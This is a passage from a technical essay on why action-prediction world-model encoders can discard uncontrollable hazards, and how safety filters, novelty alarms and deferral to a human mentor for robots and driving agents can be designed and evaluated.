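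Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six objectives, using 20,000 transitions and three random seeds (independent repeats from different starting values). Several of the objectives are versions of a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which learns by predicting the next embedding instead of the next image. After training, a linear classifier tried to read the bit from the frozen embedding. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and Pendharkar counted the bit as retained at 0.75 or above. A second environment, GridWorld, showed the bit over a drifting texture with a marker for the agent. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation when the actions were random:

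| Training objective | 12 by 12 images | GridWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Predict the next embedding (JEPA) | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| JEPA with the action as an input | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
| JEPA with a term for controllable features | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.03 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| JEPA that also predicts the reward | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

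On the 12 by 12 images, the embeddings that lost the bit still varied in about 40 effective dimensions, so training had left out this feature without collapsing the whole embedding. Enlarging the basic JEPA's embedding from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. Adding the reward restored the bit, giving an accuracy of 0.77 even when only 2% of transitions had a reward label.

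Inverse dynamics did retain the bit, with an accuracy of 1.00, when the recorded actions came from an agent that knew the right answer and explored 20% of the time. If exploration picked either action equally often, the action matched the bit 90% of the time, like the driver in the earlier example who braked for 90% of hazards. The images showed no other trace of the action, so the bit was the best available clue to it. Under the same conditions, inverse dynamics dropped an exogenous bit that had no effect on the reward (accuracy 0.51). The encoder kept only the relevant bit because the demonstrator already knew which bit mattered and acted on it.

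Even with expert data, the embedding could fail to retain the fruit because the paddle's movement reveals the action, whereas nothing in Pendharkar's images does. Driving is closer to the fruit game in this respect.

### How strong the evidence is

The GridWorld results are less clear-cut than those in the first column. Accuracy for inverse dynamics averaged 0.60 and varied widely between seeds. Pendharkar attributes this to random actions that carried some information about the bit on certain seeds. With 20,000 transitions, though, the share of random actions that match the bit typically differs from one half by only about 0.35 percentage points, which seems too little to explain an accuracy of 0.60. Perhaps part of the signal survived from the encoder's random starting weights.

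A bigger weakness is the comparison with controllable bits. If uncontrollability causes the loss, the same objectives should keep a bit that the agent can switch. The basic JEPA and the version with the action as an input lost controllable bits too, at 0.51. The version with a term for controllable features averaged 0.67 on them, but only because one seed reached 1.00 while the others stayed near chance. Inverse dynamics kept controllable bits perfectly, but Pendharkar reports that result only for informed actions. The experiment therefore lacks the most useful comparison, inverse dynamics with random actions on both a controllable and an uncontrollable bit. The information calculation predicts that inverse dynamics would keep the controllable bit and could ignore the uncontrollable one. The near-chance result agrees with the second part of that prediction, but the first part remains untested.

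Pendharkar also acknowledges that the work is a single-author preprint using tiny, synthetic images, and makes no claim about how often such losses occur in natural data or in large pretrained models.

The test's main limitation for an agent that relies on novelty is that the bit was never new, since it took both values thousands of times during training. The test therefore shows that an encoder can ignore familiar variation, but it doesn't show how the encoder would respond to the first wrong-way car. The classifier was also trained with the correct bit for every example, whereas a novelty score is computed without such labels, and a bit that a classifier can recover may still barely change the score.

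Pendharkar did measure distance in one run, after rescaling each embedding by its overall spread. The average embeddings for the two values of the bit were 0.105 apart with the basic JEPA and about 2 apart with the encoder that reconstructed images. A distance score on the JEPA embedding would therefore barely change when the bit changed. There is no such figure for inverse dynamics.

### Why a sufficient objective can still lose the bit

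These results seem to conflict with a theorem. Rakelly and colleagues prove that one predictive objective, forward information, is sufficient for every reward function they consider, and in their game it preserved the fruit. Yet all the JEPA versions that learned without reward lost Pendharkar's bit. Forward information is the number of bits that the current embedding and action reveal about the next embedding:

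I(Z′; Z, A) = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A)

Part of the explanation is that the theorem assumes the reward depends only on the state. In Pendharkar's task, the reward depends on whether the action matches the current bit, and the next image shows neither the match nor the old bit. Rakelly and colleagues say in a footnote that forward information can fail in such a case, because a feature may determine which action is rewarded without improving the prediction of the next state.

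Encoding a coin-flip bit adds 1 bit to H(Z′), because the next embedding varies more. It also adds 1 bit to H(Z′ | Z, A), because neither the current embedding nor the action helps predict the next flip. Forward information is H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A), so it is the same with or without the bit. If the next image showed whether the action had matched the current bit, that bit would help predict the image, and the best embedding would have to keep it.

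The fruit is different because it falls predictably and the game shows whether the player caught it, so a model can predict much about later images from the fruit's current position. Most road hazards also help predict later images. For example, an approaching car keeps approaching, and an injured person is still there in the next image.

The reward can't be the whole explanation, however, because JEPA with the action as an input also lost the controllable bit. That bit switches according to the action, so its current value and the action together determine its next value. Encoding it adds 1 bit to H(Z′) and nothing to H(Z′ | Z, A), so an embedding that maximized forward information would have to include it, but the trained network's embedding did not.

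Forward information rewards an embedding for containing as much predictable content as possible, while a JEPA reduces the error in predicting its own embeddings, with an extra term that keeps them varied to prevent collapse. The moving background can supply that variety, so the network can do well on this objective without encoding the patch. The theorem also assumes perfect optimization and data that cover every state and action, whereas Pendharkar's networks trained for 4,000 steps.

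Predictability affects what a JEPA keeps. In another of Pendharkar's synthetic environments, the basic JEPA's accuracy at recovering the bit was 1.00 when the bit never changed and 0.61 ± 0.13 when it was a coin flip, although the bit determined the reward equally in both cases.

### Robots with a missing sensor

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports experiments closer to real robots, in which the embedding lacks the hazard because the robot arm's camera can't see it. The encoders aren't trained to predict actions, so the experiments can't show what action prediction discards, but they do show how the missing hazard affects a safety system that relies on the embedding.

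In one task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and should lift it before the wax passes 72°C. A safety filter overrides the robot's planned action when it predicts harm. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it used both a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

Plain accuracy largely hid this. A classifier using the colour-camera embedding was 87% accurate at judging whether the wax was currently too hot, but only 63% accurate when safe and unsafe cases counted equally. The embedding contained an estimated 22% of the information needed to answer the question, compared with 85% when both cameras were used.

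The colour-only filter also had trouble choosing what to do. It could intervene and then leave the pan on the hotplate, because its world model didn't capture that lifting the pan prevents overheating. Deferring to a mentor would help with this part of the problem, since the agent would only need to know that something is wrong.

The other task is closer to a novelty threshold. The arm must tip an opaque bottle, which is either empty or full of rice, without spilling. The camera shows a spill once it happens, but it doesn't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. A model using only the camera gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

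Kim and colleagues then used recorded spills to set each controller's threshold so that about 12% of spills would get past it. They ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one, and counted how often the controller stopped the pour:

| Sensors | Stopped with a full bottle | Stopped with an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 86% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 86% | 40% |

With the camera alone, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate were nearly equal because the camera could hardly distinguish full bottles from empty ones. Lowering the threshold prevented spills only by stopping almost every pour. The touch sensor detected just as many full bottles and let the robot pour 60% of the empty ones.

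For the wax, the researchers also trained the model to reconstruct infrared images from the colour camera. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. It tended to intervene earlier and at more variable temperatures, because the colour image still contained little evidence of the heat.

The designers knew about both hazards, had labelled examples of them and could choose a sensor to match. They would have none of these advantages with a hazard nobody had thought of.

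### The missing experiment

A direct test would train an encoder by action prediction, set a novelty threshold on familiar data, introduce an unfamiliar hazard that the agent can't control, and count how often the agent defers. No published experiment seems to do all of this, although a limited search could have missed one.

Recent work on action-prediction encoders mostly adds distractors that are irrelevant to the task. *CF-JEPA* slides coloured rectangles along the edges of the image, where they never cover the task. On a task with a thin robot arm, two rectangles reduced the success rate of Ivashkov and colleagues' method from 0.66 to 0.10, and almost all the variation in its embedding collapsed onto a single direction. The new method still reached 0.48. The paper leaves to future research the case of a person working next to the robot, where an uncontrollable feature would matter.

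Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, describe a related way an alarm can fail to go off. If a learned model responds too weakly to changes in the robot's actions, an unfamiliar action can produce a predicted embedding that looks familiar, so the novelty signal stays low even though the prediction is badly wrong. Training the model to respond more strongly to actions improved detection, including on a real robot. In this case the model fails to distinguish actions rather than hazards, but the effect on the alarm is similar.

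*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares fifteen detectors of unfamiliar situations in six simulated environments, with faults in what the agent observes, what its actions do or how the world behaves. The detectors work on the simulator's own state variables or, in the one game with pixel observations, on a fixed random compression of the image. Neither input comes from a learned encoder that could have discarded relevant features. The paper's new detector includes a reverse model, but this predicts the previous state from the next state and the action, rather than predicting the action.

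| Work | Encoder learns by predicting actions | Feature tested | New after training | Measures alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakelly and colleagues | Yes | Relevant, uncontrollable | No | No |
| Pendharkar | Yes | Relevant, uncontrollable | No | No |
| *CF-JEPA* | Yes | Harmless distractor | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Hazard hidden from the camera | No | Yes |
| Mittag and colleagues | No | Faults in sensors, actions or dynamics | Yes | Yes |

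Among studies of deferral, the benchmark by Danesh and colleagues comes closest to such a test. Its agents train without an expert and must then decide when to hand control to one in changed environments. But the benchmark doesn't isolate what an action-prediction encoder drops.

The missing experiment will need to control for time. Mittag and colleagues found that eight of their fifteen detectors appeared to detect a fault in runs where nothing had gone wrong, because the scores drifted during an episode. They therefore compare each score after a fault with the score at the same moment in a matching normal run. In earlier work with this method, one detector's performance fell from 0.90 to 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Without the same control, a novelty score that rose during every journey would appear to detect a wrong-way car that entered halfway through.

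## Ways to keep hazards visible and what they cost

A designer who suspects that an action-prediction embedding omits hazards can add training targets, split the embedding, keep more of the image or install a separate alarm. Each remedy preserves a different subset of the four freeway hazards, and most also bring back some of the noise that action prediction removed.

### Training on reward or harm

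The most direct remedy is to make the encoder predict the reward, or whether harm occurred, as well as the action. In Pendharkar's test, a few reward labels were enough to restore the lost bit. The encoder kept both bits that affected the reward, including the one the agent couldn't control, and dropped the two that didn't. Pendharkar's system predicted embeddings rather than actions, but adding a reward loss should have much the same effect on a system that predicts actions.

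This brings back little of the noise, though it can bring back some. For example, a storm that delays everyone lowers the reward, so the encoder has to represent it even if no way of driving would shorten the delay.

The timing of the labels is a bigger problem, because the current reward contains no trace of a wrong-way car that is still far away. Control theory has a measure that looks ahead, which Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, apply to embeddings. Leaving out a discount factor, it is:

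V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

The number ℓ(z) is negative if the embedding z shows a failure and positive otherwise. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the agent will meet from now on if it acts as well as it can. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If a fallen tree blocks the road 50 metres ahead, ℓ is still positive, but V is already negative. An encoder that had to predict V would need to represent the tree before the crash.

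With labels like these, the encoder can learn to represent ice if the data include skids, wrong-way cars if the data include collisions, and the injured person if the reward counts people outside the car. To learn to represent the cracked pier, it would need labels about bridges, which a company that trains cars is unlikely to collect. A new kind of hazard has no labels, so the encoder's response to it is as unpredictable as before.

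Labels also can't make up for information missing from the sensor data. In the wax experiment by Kim and colleagues, the colour-only safety filter usually failed even though an infrared camera had provided a label for every training step.

### Separate parts for what the agent can and can't control

Another remedy is to reserve part of the embedding for uncontrollable features. *Iso-Dream* (2022) does this with a world model that has three branches. The first predicts how a controllable state, s, changes in response to the agent's action. The second predicts how an uncontrollable state, z, changes without taking the action as input, and the third stores whatever stays still. The model combines all three outputs to reconstruct each image, so it has to represent other traffic somewhere. A small network also predicts the action from consecutive values of s, which draws controllable features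 into the first branch.

The designer decides for each environment whether the policy receives z, the uncontrollable state. In tests on simulated bodies with videos playing behind them, the researchers trained the uncontrollable branch and then discarded it. The agent scored 911 on a walking task, compared with 655 for DreamerV2, a world model with a single undivided state. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the policy received z and predictions of its next few values, because other vehicles matter to a driver.

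*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that action prediction didn't always separate the branches cleanly. The controllable branch sometimes captured all the movement in the image, while the uncontrollable branch learned almost nothing. This is the familiar problem that action prediction doesn't penalize useless features. The successor system, Iso-Dream++, therefore feeds opposite actions into each branch from the same starting state. Training makes the predicted outcomes differ as much as possible in the controllable branch and as little as possible in the other. A gate also lets the agent's state influence z at certain moments, such as when other drivers brake because the agent has cut in.

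In CARLA, the agent had 1,000 steps to drive as far as possible on a highway with 30 other moving vehicles. After 500,000 training steps, Iso-Dream++ had an average return of about 60, and DreamerV2 about 10. The Denoised MDP of Wang, Du and colleagues, which acts only on features that are both controllable and relevant, had about 25. These systems differ in many ways, so a comparison within Iso-Dream++ is more informative. Predicting the uncontrollable part, z, for 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead gave similar results, and not predicting it at all did significantly worse, so it was worth keeping for driving.

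But z can only be included or left out as a whole, so if it contains both the wrong-way car and the umbrellas beyond the barrier, the policy receives both or neither. Iso-Dream++ weights its predictions before they reach the policy, but the weights vary by time step, not by feature. A policy can still learn from reward to ignore the umbrellas, but a novelty score computed from z has no such training, so it would respond to both.

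It also matters which branch each hazard ends up in. Ice belongs in s because the model predicts s only from its own past and the action. Moving vehicles went mainly into z. Mountains and trees went into the controllable branch because steering changes how they move across the camera's view. The injured person and the cracked pier would probably go there too. With a fixed camera, a motionless hazard could instead end up in the branch for still objects, which the policy never receives.

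Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, separate controllable from uncontrollable features without reconstructing images or, in their main method, predicting actions. They train the controllable part with a forward model that receives the action, and the uncontrollable part with one that doesn't. They also train a network to predict the uncontrollable part from the controllable part, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. In a version of the fruit-catching game, the controllable part tracked the paddle and the uncontrollable part tracked the falling object, which action prediction had represented poorly in the tests by Rakelly and colleagues.

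The researchers tested decision-making in randomly generated mazes with over 25 million possible layouts. The representation stored the agent's position as two numbers and the walls as a map of 36. A network that estimated action values from both parts learned to find a key about as well as one trained directly on reward. When the researchers replaced the action-aware forward model with an inverse model, which predicts the action taken, the representation separated position from walls less precisely and the agent did poorly. For example, in a dead end where the only way out is left, the other three actions all leave the agent where it is, so an inverse model can't tell which of them it took, while a forward model can predict the result of all four.

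Planning three moves ahead improved the agent's performance further. The planner predicted only the controllable part and held the uncontrollable part fixed, since walls don't move. The walls therefore still influenced the decision. The same shortcut would be dangerous on a freeway. A planner that looks three seconds ahead and treats a car travelling at 30 metres per second as fixed will misplace it by 90 metres. Kooi and colleagues mention adding safety constraints to the planner as future work.

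*CF-JEPA*, from October 2026, splits an embedding of 192 numbers into a controllable part of 128 and an uncontrollable part of 64. One inverse model learns to predict the action from the controllable part. A second tries to predict it from the uncontrollable part, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. The planner picks actions that bring the controllable part close to that of a goal image, and it doesn't use the uncontrollable part.

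This works well against harmless distractors. With 64 coloured rectangles around the edge of the block-pushing task, *CF-JEPA* succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 27% for the undivided action-prediction system of Ivashkov and colleagues. With 32 rectangles in a task about moving between two rooms, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46%. Without distractors, however, it was not the best system on any of the four main tasks.

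On the block-pushing task, planning with only the controllable part of the embedding worked better with two rectangles in the scene (87%) than with none (78%). The paper attributes this to training, which forces both parts of the embedding to contain something. Without rectangles, nothing in the scene was uncontrollable, so some information about the block went into the part the planner doesn't use. Measurements of the embedding support this explanation, since the controllable part contained more about the block's position and angle when there were rectangles. A strict split can therefore hide from the planner even things the agent controls.

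A designer could compute a second novelty score from the 64 unused numbers, but the noise is now concentrated in them. *CF-JEPA* pushes its embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution. If the 64 numbers were independent with a standard deviation of 1, a hazard that moved one of them by 5 would add 25 to a squared distance that already varies by about 23. Splitting the embedding at least keeps this variation out of the controllable part's score, so the designer can set a separate threshold for each score.

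### Keeping more of the image

An encoder that has to reconstruct the image can't discard a feature just because the agent doesn't control it. Pendharkar's reconstruction encoder kept every bit in the test, including the irrelevant ones. On a freeway, such an encoder would represent the wrong-way car, but also the traffic beyond the barrier.

Small hazards can still disappear, because the reconstruction loss sums the squared error over pixels. Suppose a distant car covers 4 pixels, and leaving it out makes each of them wrong by 1, the full range from black to white. That adds 4 to the loss. Leaves that cover 410 pixels, about a tenth of a 64 by 64 image, add 4.1 if each of their pixels is wrong by 0.1. Encoding the leaves therefore reduces the loss about as much as encoding the car, so an encoder with limited capacity may keep the leaves and drop the car.

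Camera resolution also limits how early an encoder can detect a hazard, and no choice of training objective can remove that limit. The CARLA agents received 64 by 64 images with a 60-degree view. A car 1.8 metres wide fills the width of one pixel at 100 metres and about a quarter of a pixel at 400 metres. If the agent's car and an oncoming car approach each other at a combined 60 metres per second, the oncoming car first fills a pixel's width less than two seconds before impact.

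Forward prediction should keep most road hazards and drop static, but it can also let predictable distractors back into the embedding. LeWM, the world model that *CF-JEPA* builds on, learns by forward prediction and has no inverse model. Two rectangles sliding along the edge of the image at constant speed reduced its success from 86% to 7% on the robot arm task and from 96% to 1% on the block-pushing task. A network trained to redraw the arm scene from LeWM's embedding could no longer recover the arm. The rectangles probably took over the embedding because they were easy to predict.

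### An alarm based on disagreement

Instead of changing the embedding that the agent acts on, a designer can add a second alarm. The uncertainty-aware safety filter of Seo and colleagues combines a check for known dangers with a check for unfamiliar ones. The known dangers come from harm labels and the safety value V. For the unfamiliar ones, five small networks (ten in the simplest task) each predict the next embedding from the current embedding and the proposed action. Each network outputs a range of possibilities rather than a single guess, and the score is:

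u = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

If the networks have learned that a television shows static, they all predict the same wide range, so averaging their predictions changes nothing and u is zero. If each network instead predicts a different narrow range, the average is much more spread out than any one prediction, and u is large. The score is therefore meant to rise with a lack of experience but not with ordinary randomness.

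The researchers set the threshold ε using familiar recordings that they held back from training. In a task with blocks, they took the 95th percentile of u within each of 100 recordings, sorted the results and used the 96th smallest. If new recordings come from the same source, there is at least a 95% probability that u will exceed the threshold on no more than 5% of a new recording's steps. Like simpler thresholds, this one limits false alarms but not missed hazards.

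The filter overrides the robot's planned action if u exceeds ε or the safety value is too low. It then switches to a fallback policy, which steers towards safe and familiar situations. If u also exceeds ε for the fallback action, the robot stops and asks a person for help.

In the simplest test, a simulated car had to stay out of a region that never appeared in training. The safety monitor misclassified about 5% of unsafe states as safe. When the researchers replaced the disagreement score with a measure of how common the embedding was in training, regardless of the action, the figure rose to 44%. They explain that a world model often maps an unfamiliar situation to an embedding that resembles familiar ones. In one example, the model predicted that the car would jump from a danger zone absent from its training data to a safe place.

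A harder task required a simulated robot arm to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers ran each version from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known dangers only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known dangers and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
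| Known dangers and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Adding the disagreement score cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known dangers, but increased the number of overridden actions fivefold. The version in the last row doesn't separate a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness. It failed slightly less often, but because it responds to both, it left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

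Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot playing Jenga. It reduced failures when the researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. Changing the target block's colour didn't stop the robot, but more drastic changes to the scene did. These were only a few demonstrations, and the method otherwise assumes that no visual distractions appear during operation, so the experiments don't show how many harmless novelties would stop the robot.

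### Giving the alarm its own eyes

The disagreement score still depends on an embedding. The filter's embedding comes from a model trained to rebuild images, which favors representing uncontrollable things. If a designer computed the same score on an action-prediction embedding that omits the wrong-way car, it would miss the car, as would the novelty score it was supposed to back up.

An independent alarm therefore needs to work on the whole image or have its own encoder. One candidate for that encoder is a general-purpose vision network trained on a broad collection of photographs rather than one robot's recordings. It was never trained to predict the agent's actions, so action prediction can't have removed anything from its features.

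The alarm would probably work best on hazards that look unusual, such as a person lying on the shoulder or a sheet of ice that reflects the sky. It could catch the wrong-way car only if the features preserved the car's position and direction, and a summary of the whole image may blur both. The crack in the pier may be too thin to register. The alarm would also respond to harmless oddities, such as a lorry with strange paintwork.

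### Combining two alarms

Suppose the agent's embedding score has a 1% false-alarm rate, and a separate image alarm has a 5% false-alarm rate and catches 90% of hazards. The agent defers when either one goes off. False alarms then occur on at most 6% of steps, the sum of the two rates. At most 10% of hazards go unnoticed, because the image alarm alone catches 90%. These limits hold even if the two alarms' errors are correlated.

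The expected-cost rule determines whether the image alarm is worth adding. As before, suppose a call costs 1, an accident costs 20,000 and the mentor prevents 90% of the expected harm. Suppose also that every hazard would otherwise cause an accident, and that the embedding score detects hazards only by chance, so it catches 1% of them. The image alarm then raises detection by at least 89 percentage points, which saves at least 16,020 per hazard on average. It also adds up to 50,000 false alarms per million steps:

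| Hazards per million steps | Harm prevented | Cost of extra false alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,602,000 | 50,000 | 1,552,000 |
| 10 | 160,200 | 50,000 | 110,200 |
| 1 | 16,020 | 50,000 | −33,980 |

Deferring to the mentor only when the alarm goes off breaks even at about 3 hazards per million steps. Asking at every step would be worthwhile only above about 56 per million, so even a fairly noisy alarm makes deferral worthwhile for much rarer hazards.

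The agent could also respond to the image alarm by slowing down instead of calling. If slowing down costs 0.4 and prevents 80% of the harm, the break-even point falls to about 1.4 hazards per million steps. The filter of Seo and colleagues works similarly. The robot tries a fallback action first and asks a person only if the fallback is also uncertain.

The 90% is the least reliable number in the calculation, because designers can't measure it without examples of the new hazards. If the image alarm caught only 20% of new hazards, the break-even point would rise to about 15 per million steps.

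How often the mentor gets a call also depends on the length of a step. With a 6% false-alarm rate and ten images a second, the mentor would again get a call about every two seconds. With one decision a minute, the calls would come about every 17 minutes, but a wrong-way car can appear and hit the agent between two decisions.

### The television comes back

An image alarm partly restores the noisy-television problem, because it covers the whole image again. A disagreement score can stay low for randomness that was common in training, but a new kind of harmless randomness can still raise it. Combining the image alarm with the embedding score has an advantage over using the image alarm alone, because the designer can set a high threshold for the noisy image alarm while the embedding score stays sensitive to small changes in what the agent controls.

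The agent can also learn from its mentor's answers. If the mentor looks at a strangely painted lorry and says to drive on, the agent can store the case, as in the rule of Plaut and colleagues, and not ask the next time it sees something similar. It would then ask about each recurring harmless novelty only once or a few times.

The agent could learn to ignore a real hazard. With 10 hazards per million steps, the mentor receives up to 60,000 false alarms for about 9 real ones, or one real alarm in roughly 6,700. The mentor may start dismissing alarms without looking, and the agent would store those dismissals as evidence of safety. A correct outcome can also mislead the agent. If a car crosses a patch of ice without skidding, the agent may record ice as harmless.

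Counting harmless alarms isn't enough to justify silence either. If one kind of alarm has been harmless n times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harm is about 3/n, by a standard statistical rule. After 300 harmless alarms, that limit is 1%. With the costs used here, ignoring an alarm makes sense only if the probability of harm is below 1 in 18,000, and showing that would take about 54,000 harmless alarms of the same kind in a row.

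A mentor who understands the situation can do better than a count by explaining that the barrier makes the far traffic harmless. The agent can use that explanation only if its features show which side of the barrier a car is on. If it learns only from the mentor's answers, the rule "cars near the barrier are harmless" fits every case it has seen. Dismissing only scenes that closely match a stored one would be safer, but the far traffic keeps appearing in new arrangements, so the agent has to generalize across them to stop calling the mentor about ordinary traffic. The wrong-way car differs from that traffic by only a few metres.
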